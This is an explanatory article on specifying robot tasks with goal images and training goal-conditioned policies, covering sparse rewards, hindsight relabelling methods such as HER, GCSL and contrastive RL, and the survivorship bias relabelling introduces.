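# Goal images and goal-conditioned policies as a way of specifying robot tasks

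## What does it mean to give a robot a task as a picture of the result?

A goal image is a picture that tells a robot how a scene should look when a task is done. For example, someone photographs a kitchen after tidying it and gives the robot the photograph a week later. The robot then moves things until the view from its own camera matches the photograph. It chooses its movements using a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current observation and a goal. Because the goal is an input, one network can be used for many goals, and a new photograph can specify a new task without new training, at least in principle.

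### States, goals and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A state, s, is a full description of the world at one moment, including where every object is, how the robot's joints are bent, and how fast everything is moving. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors capture, such as a camera frame that shows the front of a cupboard but not the inside. An action, a, is one command to the motors. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state or, in practice, the observation. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A reward is a number the learner receives after each action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

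An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), that probability also depends on the goal g.

The goal seldom has to specify the whole state. A goal function, φ, maps a full state to the features that matter. In *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019), for example, a robot must push a box to a target. The state covers both the robot and the box, but φ(s) keeps only the position of the box, so the arm may end up anywhere. In an example from *USHER* (2022), φ keeps a robot's location and velocity and drops the rest. Each goal therefore corresponds to a region of the state space, even when it looks like a single point.

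Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, write the reward in its usual form. If action a leads from state s to state s′, then

r(s, a, g) = 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise.

The double bars stand for distance and ε is a tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out, two continuous values are never exactly equal. Researchers call this reward sparse because a near miss gets the same −1 as a wild one. The route affects the total reward only through its length, with shorter routes scoring higher. An attempt that first reaches the goal on its fortieth action has a total of −39 by then, compared with −9 for one that gets there on its tenth.

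### From grid squares to photographs

The idea is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for goals that change while the machine is at work. The standard example is a delivery robot that takes orders, which she uses in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, that also explains the mechanics. The program keeps a table, DG(s, a, g). Each entry estimates how many steps it takes to get from situation s to situation g if the robot starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The policy looks up the current situation and the goal and takes the action with the smallest entry. After a move to s′, the program adjusts the entry towards 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g), where the minimum is over the next actions a′. This is the one step taken plus the best estimate from the new situation. The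 user specifies only the goal and doesn't need to write a reward function.

Kaelbling also noticed that a move from s to s′ gives information about the distance to every possible g, not just the current goal. So she had the program update the entries for all goals after each move. It then learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning, the standard reward-driven method of the day. Her test domain was synthetic, however, and the table needs an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. With four moves, a grid of 100 squares needs 40,000 entries, and a grid of 10,000 squares needs 400 million. A table for photographs would be too large for anyone to build.

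The solution was to replace the table with a function that generalises. A value function estimates the long-term reward to expect from a state. Sutton and colleagues' Horde architecture of 2011 still learned a separate one for each goal, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these separate functions with a single network, V(s, g; θ), which takes the goal g as a second input alongside the state s and has adjustable parameters θ. One of their tests used Lava World, a small grid maze with deadly squares. They gave the network one grid of pixels showing the current room and another showing the desired state. They trained it with a random half of all possible states as goals, and it produced useful policies for the other half.

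So the instruction was already a picture, though a simple one in which each pixel recorded only whether that spot held the agent, lava, empty space or a door. Schaul and colleagues said they would sidestep "the thorny issue of where goals come from, and how they are represented". That issue is minor in a maze, but it is most of the difficulty in giving a robot a task in a kitchen.

Two more steps led to goals given as camera images. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) made training far more efficient by storing a failed attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal. In 2018 Nair and colleagues published RIG, which Wang and colleagues list among the methods for visual goals. By 2020 photographs were standard enough that Batra, Chang and colleagues included them in *Rearrangement* as one way to state a task, along with coordinates, logical predicates, written language and letting the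 robot explore the finished scene beforehand. Their proposal covers any task that consists of bringing a physical environment into a specified state, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. They trace the robotic side of it to the MIT copy demo, in which a robot viewed a structure of toy blocks and used its arm to build another like it.

Tidying is the natural use for a goal image, since someone can photograph a room while it is in order and give the robot the photograph later. *Flow as Flow* (Seno, Yashima and colleagues, 2026) takes this as its motivating case. Its system first predicts how the robot's gripper should move across the picture to get from the current view to the goal image, then moves the robot accordingly. On a real Toyota household robot, it succeeded in 58% of attempts, averaged over 13 tasks with 20 attempts each. Success ranged from 90% for pushing in a chair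 to 15% for stacking a block. A simpler policy that took the goal image directly, without the intermediate prediction, succeeded in 22% of attempts. A photograph of the result is therefore a workable way to instruct a robot in 2026, but it is not yet dependable. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (2026) sets a related problem in simulation, where an agent must rearrange the furniture in an unfamiliar room to match one small picture taken from above.

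### What the picture replaces

The main attraction of goal images is that nobody has to write a reward function for each task. Writing one would be easy for a box on a table, but for a tidy kitchen it would require a program that recognises every object in the camera's view, checks whether each is where it belongs and scores the whole scene. *Dynamical Distance Adaptation in Goal-Conditioned Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reward engineering becomes cumbersome when goals are diverse. With goal images, the reward formula stays the same for every task and only the goal g changes.

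Goal images are also plentiful, because any state the robot has recorded can serve as a goal. Ten minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 6,000 candidate goals, and no one has to label them. This matters most in training, which requires many goals.

Goal images are harder for the user to get, because the scene has to exist before anyone can photograph it. Batra and colleagues describe stating a goal "simply by taking a picture", but Seno and colleagues arranged the objects by hand into the finished configuration before each trial, took the goal photograph and then put everything back to the start. When Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a goal-image policy in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, a human operator first performed the task to produce the picture. A user who has to do the task in order to specify it gains nothing by giving it to the robot. Tidying a room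 avoids this problem if the user has a photograph from when the room was last tidy.

A task can also be specified with a hand-written reward function, which can express nearly anything, including a penalty for broken glass, provided that someone writes it and the sensors can measure what it mentions. A full demonstration shows how to do the work as well as the result, but a person has to perform every task. Demonstrations can also serve as training data instead of instructions, and Seno and colleagues collected about 30 per task to train their policies. A written instruction takes the least effort and leaves out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper, but it is imprecise about position. For example, "beside the vase" doesn't specify which side or how far away. Bui and colleagues call language spatially ambiguous and goal images "often over-specified and difficult to obtain".

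Precision does not guarantee better performance, either. In the Toyota experiments, the plain policy reached 38% with written instructions and 22% with goal images. I would not use that gap to rank the two in general, because the goal photographs came from a fixed webcam while the robot acted on its head and wrist cameras, which may well have made the pictures harder to use.

A robot can restore a room without a photograph of it. In *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), an operator drives the robot around to build a map of the scene, an experimenter swaps the places of half the objects, and the robot carries them back to their positions on the map. The map lists objects and places, so it leaves out details that a photograph would include, such as the light on the wall.

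### The mug, the vase and two defects

Suppose a robot must put a mug on a shelf beside a glass vase. The user gives it a photograph from last week, when the mug was in the right place. The photograph also shows morning light on the wall and a newspaper on the counter below. It is now evening, and the newspaper has been recycled.

Let the acceptable set A contain every end state the user would be content with. In each of these, the mug is upright on the shelf next to an undamaged vase, and nothing else was broken or spilled in getting it there. The distance between mug and vase can vary by some centimetres, and the hour and the newspaper don't matter. Batra and colleagues call the same kind of set S*, and note that an experiment's designer typically knows it while the robot gets only the goal specification. In the furniture benchmark, for example, the agent receives a picture, but success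 depends on whether every movable piece stands at its designated position.

Let M be the set of end states that the image match accepts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* gives each goal g a test f_g, which returns 1 if a state meets the goal and 0 if not, so M is the set of all states s with f_g(s) = 1. For a goal image, let φ(s) be the camera's picture of s, or a compressed version of it. M then contains the states whose picture φ(s) lies within ε of the goal image, so it depends on how the distance between two pictures is measured.

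Ideally M would equal A. It can fail in two directions.

Over-specification means that A contains states outside M, so the goal excludes end states that the user would accept. One example is the mug beside the vase in the evening, with a bare counter. A policy that takes the picture literally would have to find a newspaper and restore the morning light, which no sequence of arm movements can do.

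Some experimental evidence suggests that surplus detail in a goal image does harm. Bui and colleagues trained one policy to push blocks to match a goal image and another to follow two points that a person clicks on the camera view. With three blocks on the table, the goal-image policy moved a block to a target in 40% of attempts and the clicked-point policy in 70%. The success rates for pushing two blocks together were also 40% and 70%. They suspect that the person staging the goal photographs accidentally nudged neighbouring blocks, and that these changes distracted the policy. That explanation is unconfirmed, and with ten attempts per task, each gap is only three successes. Still, the clicked-point policy did better in all eight comparisons they ran.

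The way people word their requests also shows the problem. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), where a model that handles both pictures and text controls the robot, the instruction to copy a target image comes with a written note on what to match. For an arrangement of blocks, the note lists "color, relative position, and spacing"; for fruit, it lists the identity of each fruit instead of colour. The notes serve as φ by specifying which features matter, which the photograph alone cannot do.

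Under-specification means that M contains states outside A, so some end states satisfy the goal even though the user would reject them. Suppose the vase has a crack on the side that faces the wall. The camera image looks the same as it did last week, so the match succeeds. Batra and colleagues warn more generally that an object that does not appear in the goal image could be in any number of places out of view, and that a picture is a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another.

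The term also covers a failure that no comparison of end states can detect, because the user may care about the trajectory. Suppose two attempts finish in the same state. In the first, the robot lifts the mug over the vase and sets it down. In the second, it uses the mug to push the vase to the edge of the shelf, then drags the vase back. The end state belongs to both A and M, yet the user would forbid the second attempt if asked. The reward depends only on φ(s′) and g, so it cannot distinguish the two attempts, and the second scores higher if it takes fewer steps. Batra and colleagues explicitly take no stand on the intermediate states of a solution. One could add to the state a record of whether the gripper ever touched the vase, which would make that history part of the end state, but a photograph of a shelf does not show that record.

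Both defects can hold at once, because A and M can overlap without either containing the other:

| End state, with the mug on the shelf beside the vase | User accepts (in A) | Match accepts (in M) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning light, newspaper on the counter, vase intact | yes | yes |
| Evening light, bare counter, vase intact | yes | no |
| Morning light, newspaper on the counter, vase cracked at the back | no | yes |

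Adjusting ε does not fix this. Suppose a crude match counts the pixels that differ, and the newspaper covers 900 of them and the mug 150. (The numbers are invented.) To accept a bare counter in unchanged light, ε must be at least 900 pixels, but the match then also accepts a kitchen with the newspaper in place and no mug on the shelf. If ε is below 150, so that the mug is required, the newspaper is required too. A better measure than counting pixels would draw the boundary of M elsewhere, but the photograph itself still wouldn't show that the mug matters and the newspaper doesn't.

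## How does a robot learn to reach goals without a hand-written reward?

The sparse reward saves people from writing a new formula for each task, but it is very hard to learn from. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and almost never produces the scene in the goal image, and until it does, every action earns −1. Most methods in use address this problem with hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever the robot did achieve as if it had been the goal.

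### Why a sparse reward gives almost no signal

*Hindsight Experience Replay*, by Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and each action flips one of them. Each attempt starts from a random row, has another random row as its goal, and lasts n flips. A person who saw both rows would flip the bits that differ, but the program has to learn to do this from the rewards alone. With 50 bits there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible rows, and one attempt passes through at most 51 of them, so random flipping finds the goal no more than about once in 22 trillion attempts.

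The program in this experiment was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a, g). This is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can towards goal g, much like an entry in Kaelbling's distance table. For each recorded step from s to s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

which is the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, the value in these experiments, an endless run of −1s adds up to −50. If no attempt has ever reached g, all the estimates for g sink towards −50, whichever action they belong to, and the policy has no reason to prefer one action to another.

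With the sparse reward alone, the network solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits (a 13-bit row has 8,192 possible states). An extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states does not help with long rows, because there are far too many states to visit. Partial credit would help. The reward −‖s − g‖² is minus the number of wrong bits, so every correct flip raises it. But writing such a reward requires knowing what counts as progress. With hindsight relabelling and no partial credit, the same network solved rows of up to 50 bits.

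### Relabelling a failed attempt

Hindsight Experience Replay, or HER, works like this:

1. Pick a goal g and let the current policy act for it, with some random noise so that it tries new actions.
2. Store every step of the attempt in a large memory, the replay buffer, together with g and the reward.
3. Copy each step, and in the copy replace g with g′ = φ(s), where s is a state that the same attempt reached later.
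4. Recompute the reward in the copy, using g′ in the usual formula.
5. Draw a random batch of steps from the buffer, update the Q estimates on them, and adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

Step 3 is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. Closing the gripper on a mug's handle and raising the arm lifts the mug, whatever the robot was trying to achieve. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, like Q-learning, so that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. For any state, the program must also be able to find a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial with goal images, because the camera frame from that state can serve as the goal.

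There are several ways to choose g′. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the attempt. The "future" strategy draws k states at random from those that came after the step being relabelled. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes this strategy as storing k relabelled copies of each step alongside the original. A step drawn from the buffer for training therefore still has its original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), or one in five when k = 4.

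In this example, a robot tries to put the mug on the shelf beside the vase in four large actions, though a real attempt would take dozens of small motor commands. The robot grips the mug on the counter, lifts it to shelf height, swings its arm too far to the left and sets the mug down on the draining board. Here φ(s) is the camera frame, so each new goal is a frame from the same attempt.

| Step | Reward for the original goal: mug on the shelf | Reward for the "final" goal φ(s₄): mug on the draining board | A "future" goal from one random draw, and its reward |
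|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ → s₁, grips the mug | −1 | −1 | φ(s₂), mug held at shelf height: −1 |
| s₁ → s₂, lifts it | −1 | −1 | φ(s₂), mug held at shelf height: 0 |
| s₂ → s₃, swings left | −1 | −1 | φ(s₄), mug on the draining board: −1 |
| s₃ → s₄, sets it down | −1 | 0 | φ(s₄), mug on the draining board: 0 |

Under the original goal, the four steps look equally bad. Under the "final" goal, if the mug then stays put and we ignore the discount, the estimates settle at −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the policy can learn that it was getting closer. Although nobody wanted the mug on the draining board, the second row contains a successful lift to shelf height, and a network that has learned to lift a mug there on purpose is more likely to reach the shelf on its next attempt. The relabelled goals get harder as the policy improves, without anyone having to plan the progression.

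The table also suggests some limits of relabelling. Every new goal picture comes from the same attempt, so it has the same light and newspaper as the robot's current view, and the robot gets no practice at matching a picture from another time of day. If the arm had swept the vase to the floor on its way left, the relabelled copies would include the fallen vase in the goal and count the attempt as a success. Relabelling also makes the robot overestimate its chances of reaching the goal when outcomes depend on luck.

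### The robot-arm experiments of 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a target on the table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. They used DDPG, a learning algorithm that suits continuous movements and trains a critic (a Q-network) alongside an actor (the policy).

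Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With "future" relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs. Choosing new goals from anywhere in the same attempt was enough for pushing and picking up, but only "future" with k = 4 or 8 nearly solved sliding. Results got worse when k was above 8, because too few steps kept their original goals.

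When the reward gave partial credit based on the distance between the object and its target, DDPG surprisingly failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. Relabelling also helped when only one goal mattered, though even then the arm learned faster if it practised on many goals.

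These successes took at least 160,000 simulated attempts per task. At ten seconds each, that many attempts would take a real arm more than 18 days without a break. For the pick-and-place task, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper. When the researchers moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its measurements, it succeeded in all five.

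The policy received a few numbers rather than a goal image: the gripper's position, the gap between its fingers, and the relative positions of the object and target. On the physical robot, a separate network estimated the box's position from the head camera, but the goal was still a set of coordinates.

The method spread quickly anyway. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) used it within three months. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the ubiquitous way to relabel goals when the reward is a yes or no.

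### Copying relabelled attempts

Relabelling also allows a shorter route. If the failed attempt with the mug is a success for the draining board, then it is a demonstration of how to put a mug there, and the robot can simply copy it. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built an algorithm on this observation and called it goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL. It has no reward and no value function. The robot tries for a goal with its current policy, relabels the attempt, and trains the policy to maximise the average of

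log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ, h).

The policy should give a high probability to the action the robot took at time t when the goal is the state the robot reached h steps later and h steps remain. The robot then collects new attempts with the improved policy and repeats the process.

Any earlier state paired with a later one from the same attempt gives a training example, so an attempt with 50 recorded states yields 1,225 of them. Of these, 445 span ten steps or fewer and only 55 span forty or more. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) measured this bias towards short spans in three test environments. As a result, the robot gets the least practice on long tasks, even though they require the most.

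The argument for having a robot copy its own failed attempts depends on how success is defined. Ghosh and colleagues maximise J(π), the probability that the robot is at the goal when time runs out, so a roundabout route is a perfect example of how to reach the place where it ends. If success meant taking the fewest steps, copying that route would teach detours. They add that their definition favours safe, dependable routes over short, risky ones. This is true only when the risk is of missing the goal, so the robot still isn't penalised for handling the vase roughly along the way.

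They also prove a guarantee:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J_GCSL is the imitation objective, T is the length of an attempt, C is a constant that does not depend on π, and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. Better imitation therefore raises a lower bound on the true success rate, but the bound is low. For T = 50 the penalty is 9,800α², which exceeds 1, the maximum possible value of J, unless α is below about 0.01. A second theorem is more useful but applies only when the environment has no randomness and every action has some probability of being tried in the data. Under those conditions, a policy within ε of the ideal imitator loses less than εT in success probability.

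Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on simulated tasks that included pushing, door opening and handling objects with a robot hand, and report that it beat value-based methods on several of them. Pure imitation has done less well in later comparisons, including those with the newer methods described below.

### Learning from play

The attempts can also come from people. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues recorded people playing freely with the objects in reach of a remote-controlled robot, which they steered. Nobody set tasks, labelled the recordings, cut them into episodes or put the objects back between attempts. For the same recording time, this play covered about four times as much of the space of possible interactions as task demonstrations did.

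Relabelling turns such a recording into training data for goal images. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), a program slides windows of every length between a minimum and a maximum along the recording, and uses the last observation in each window as the goal image for the actions that led up to it. Ten minutes of play at ten frames a second, with windows of one to three seconds, would give about 125,000 overlapping examples.

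Play data is hard to learn from because people get from the same start to the same end in different ways. Someone may carry the mug around the left of the vase one time and around the right another. A policy that predicts a single best action from the current view and the goal may output the average of the two, which leads straight into the vase.

Play-LMP, Lynch and colleagues' method, deals with this by adding a latent plan, a short list of numbers that represents how the robot gets to the goal. As *DreamFormer* (2026) describes it, a plan recogniser compresses a whole window into a plan, while a plan proposer receives only the current state and the goal and infers a plan that would connect them. Training keeps the proposer's plans close to the recogniser's. At run time, only the proposer is available, and the policy acts on the current state, the goal and the proposed plan.

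*PLATO* (2022), which reviews the method before modifying it, notes that the plan captures both which goal to reach and how to reach it. The user still supplies only the goal, and the plan comes from whatever people did while playing. Lynch and colleagues found that policies trained on play coped better with disturbances than policies trained on expert demonstrations, and that they kept retrying until they succeeded, plausibly because play contains fumbles and recoveries, which experts avoid.

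### Putting the original goal back

Pure imitation discards evidence about what doesn't work. From the attempt with the mug, GCSL learns how to reach the draining board but nothing about the shelf, even though the attempt is decent evidence that swinging left doesn't lead there. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, point out that a robot will relabel the results of a bad habit as successes and so strengthen the habit. HER is less prone to this because it keeps the original goal for some steps.

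Zhang and colleagues address this by using each attempt twice. The policy imitates the attempt for the relabelled goal, as in GCSL. For the original goal, the method estimates each action's chance of success from how near the attempt ended to that goal. A second network measures this nearness. It learns from past attempts which states tend to follow one another closely, so nobody has to write a distance formula. They report that the method matches or beats the leading GCSL-based and HER-based methods on their tasks.

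*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with a value function instead. The policy maximises Q, as with HER, but its objective has two further terms. The first is the GCSL term, which rewards repeating the recorded action under the relabelled goal. The second uses the goals that an attempt passed through. A slightly older copy of the policy chooses actions for a random sample of those goals, and the term keeps the current policy for the real goal close to a mixture of those actions. For example, if the robot can already lift the mug to shelf height, the actions that do so are worth trying when the goal is the shelf, even though no attempt has yet got there.

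In simulation, with numerical states, GCHR succeeded at pushing 60.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% for DDPG with HER. For picking up, the figures were 35.4% and 15.3%, and for a reaching task with a five-fingered robot hand, 75.5% and 23.4%. When the researchers removed the terms one at a time, they found that the mixture of passed-through goals mattered more than the imitation.

HER scored far lower on pushing in the GCHR experiments than its near-perfect results of 2017, most likely because it had much less training. An epoch there was 2,000 steps, whereas an epoch in 2017 was 800 attempts of many steps each. If that explains the gap, GCHR's lead mainly reflects faster learning, which was its designers' aim, and is not evidence that HER fails at pushing.

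Their theory assumes that from any state that satisfies a goal, the robot can reach any other state that satisfies the same goal. That is reasonable for an arm that can bend its joints in several ways around one box. It is false for the photograph of the shelf, because a vase cracked at the back matches the photograph as well as an intact one does, and the robot cannot mend the crack.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

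All the value-based methods described so far need a test of whether a state satisfies a goal, which is difficult when goals are images. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this test by training a critic on a classification task. Given a state, an action and a second state, the critic predicts whether the second state came later in the same attempt or was drawn at random from the whole buffer.

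The critic has the form

f(s, a, g) = u(s, a)ᵀ v(g).

Here u and v are two neural networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers of equal length, and the score f is the inner product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For each recorded step, training takes one true future state g⁺ and one random state g⁻ and maximises

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))),

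where σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The score should therefore be high for true futures and low for random states. Chance decides how far ahead g⁺ lies, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps on average.

The best possible critic has a definite meaning:

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

The numerator is how likely the robot is to be at g at some later time after taking action a in state s, with more weight on the near future. The denominator is how common g is in the data as a whole. Suppose the mug is on the shelf in 1 in 1,000 recorded states overall, but in 1 in 50 of the states that follow gripping its handle. The ratio is 20 and the score is about 3.0. If the mug is on the shelf in 1 in 2,000 of the states that follow nudging it with a closed gripper, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is about −0.7. The policy should therefore grip the handle. Since p(g) is the same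 for every action, it doesn't affect the choice, and its value isn't needed.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this score ranks actions exactly as a Q-function would if the reward were the probability of arriving at g on the next step. Relabelling makes up most of the method here, whereas HER adds it to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The score describes what tended to follow an action in past attempts at all sorts of goals, so a robot aiming for g might do better. The proof that training improves the policy also assumes a small, countable set of states and a filter that discards some of the examples. The main experiments leave out the filter because it could make performance worse in practice.

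The tests included camera images, which most earlier work had avoided. On four simulated arm tasks, every method learned once from numbers and once from images. The goal had the same form as the observation, so the image version used goal images. With numbers, only the contrastive method solved the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another. With images, it made progress on that task and on a pushing task where HER, imitation and a model-based method made none, though its success rate stayed below 50%. In a later experiment in the same paper, the success rate for image-based pushing with a fixed camera was 75%, which doesn't fit the earlier figure. When the camera was attached to the moving hand, the wall of the table hid the puck at the start, and the rate was about 35%.

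In the same paper, the contrastive method also beat goal-conditioned imitation on each of six maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, by a median of 15 percentage points. Both learned from a fixed set of recorded data. On the larger mazes, the best version of the contrastive method succeeded in 49% and 54% of attempts, against 32% and 37% for imitation. These tests represented the state and goal as numbers rather than images. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) then adapted the method to recorded robot data, with colour images for both.

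### Very deep networks

Networks in reinforcement learning are usually small, with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tried contrastive reinforcement learning with networks of up to 1,024 layers. They used the software from *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024). The critic in that software measures the distance between the two lists of numbers, and a smaller distance means a better score. Its sorting task is also harder, since it has to pick out the true future state among a batch of states from other attempts. Wang and colleagues kept the deep networks trainable with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output so that the block only has to learn a correction.

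Increasing the network from 4 layers to as many as 64 raised scores two- to five-fold on arm tasks, more than twenty-fold on long mazes and more than fifty-fold on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The deep version beat all its rivals, including HER and GCSL, in eight of ten tasks. The largest gains were on tasks that the 4-layer network had barely learned. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near the goal, so a fifty-fold gain is possible only if the 4-layer network managed 20 steps or fewer.

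Network depth mattered more than size. Eight layers of 256 units did better than four layers of 2,048 in all three environments where the researchers compared them. Performance jumped at particular depths, 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. The humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer network learned to fold the body forward and vault the wall. The reward depended only on being near the goal, so it neither required nor ruled out vaulting.

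The inputs in the depth comparisons were short lists of numbers, from 17 for the arm to 268 for the humanoid. Depth helped most with the longest list, so it could plausibly help with camera images too, but these experiments did not test that.

### Learning about every goal at once

HER relabels each step with a few goals. Updating the estimates for every goal, as Kaelbling did with a table, is very slow when each goal needs its own pass through a neural network. Matthews and colleagues made this fast with LEO, a network that takes the state but not the goal as input. It outputs a Q estimate for every combination of goal and action, so a single pass updates all of them.

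LEO was tested on a version of Craftax, a computer game with randomly generated worlds. The test used 512 goals, such as standing next to a tree or making a diamond pickaxe. Learning about all 512 slowed training by 34% compared with learning about one. Relabelling every step with every goal in the ordinary way was 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO did much better than HER on the full game, especially on hard goals, but worse on some easy ones. LEO's network doesn't receive the current goal, so it cannot focus on that goal. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it, calling the combination Dual LEO. When the goal was to collect coal, for example, LEO learned early on to succeed occasionally. This gave the ordinary network its first successes to learn from, and it then outperformed LEO. Dual LEO had the best results on the full game and, by a small margin,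 on a simpler version with 136 goals, where LEO alone did worse than HER.

On maze tasks for a four-legged robot, where the inputs were numerical and the goals were a grid of positions, LEO performed best in the smaller maze and about as well as HER and contrastive learning in the larger one. The contrastive method used two layers there, far fewer than it needed for the large gains Wang and colleagues saw.

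The older methods, HER and contrastive learning, assume that each state achieves exactly one goal, which is true when goals are coordinates or photographs but not in the game. Matthews and colleagues observe that people usually want something more abstract, such as clean dishes, which many states would satisfy, and that one state can satisfy several such goals at once. LEO can learn these goals if someone lists them in advance and a program can check each one. It cannot take a photograph as its goal because it needs a separate output for every possible goal, and there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images of 64 by 64 pixels even if every pixel is pure black or white. A robot that gets its instructions as photographs therefore still needs a network that takes the goal as an input.

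## What does hindsight relabelling get wrong?

Hindsight relabelling overstates the chance of success when outcomes depend on luck, an error researchers call hindsight bias. It also records unintended outcomes as successes, even when luck plays no part.

### How accidents drop out of the count

Hindsight relabelling uses a state as a goal only in attempts that reached it. If bad luck stops the robot before it reaches a goal g, none of that attempt's relabelled copies has g as the goal. The relabelled copies for g therefore all come from attempts that bad luck didn't stop, which *USHER* describes as survivorship bias.

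Suppose a robot can cross a room by a shortcut over a bad patch of floor that stops it 75% of the time. It tries the shortcut 100 times, always with the same goal on the far side, and reaches the goal 25 times. For each attempt, the program stores the step onto the patch once with its original goal and four times with the attempt's final state as the goal.

| Samples of the step onto the patch | Number | Successes |
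|---|---|---|
| Original goal, the far side | 100 | 25 |
| Relabelled with the far side (25 arrivals × 4) | 100 | 100 |
| All samples for the far side | 200 | 125 |
| Relabelled with the patch itself (75 stops × 4) | 300 | 300 |

In the data for the far side, the shortcut appears to work 62.5% of the time, but it actually works 25% of the time. The 75 stops on the patch are still in memory, but most of their copies count as successes at getting stuck there.

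If the true chance of success is p and the program makes k relabelled copies, the apparent chance in this set-up is

(1 + k)p / (1 + kp).

With k = 8 it rises to 75%, so more relabelling makes the error worse.

The error can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the shortcut works 25% of the time, while a detour always works but takes longer, and each extra step multiplies the value of arriving by 0.825. The detour is then the better choice if it adds up to seven steps. But if the robot uses the inflated estimate of 62.5% for the shortcut, it chooses the detour only when that adds one or two steps. When the detour adds three to seven steps, the robot takes the shortcut even though the detour is better.

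The discount of 0.825 comes from a grid-world experiment in *USHER*, where the short path ran through a risky area with the same 75% chance of stopping the robot. Over 1,000 attempts, ordinary Q-learning without relabelling learned the correct values and took the long, safe path. HER overestimated its reward and took the short path.

### When relabelling is unbiased

Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state has only one possible result. On average, its updates move the estimates towards the same targets as ordinary Q-learning, and once the estimates are correct, further training doesn't push them away. The bias arises because a hindsight goal normally carries information about which of an action's possible results occurred, and in a deterministic environment there is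 only one.

The theorem also requires that the robot can reach every goal state from every starting state. A kitchen with a glass vase doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that has broken the vase can't return to a state where the vase is whole. The proof therefore doesn't cover this kitchen, although breakage doesn't create hindsight bias by itself.

Blier and Ollivier give a counterexample for environments with randomness. They start with any environment that has a finite number of states and add one action that sends the robot to a random state and freezes it there permanently. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal. In their experiments, HER learned to choose this action every time.

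The error can be enormous. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the robot freezes itself a million times, with its goals spread evenly. Each goal gets about 1,000 attempts, and about one of them reaches it. But about 1,000 of the million freezes end in that state, whatever the robot's goal was, and with k = 4 relabelling adds four successes for each. The data for the goal then contain about 4,001 successes in 5,000 samples, or 80%, when the true chance is 0.1%. The error is larger than for the shortcut because attempts at every other goal contribute successes.

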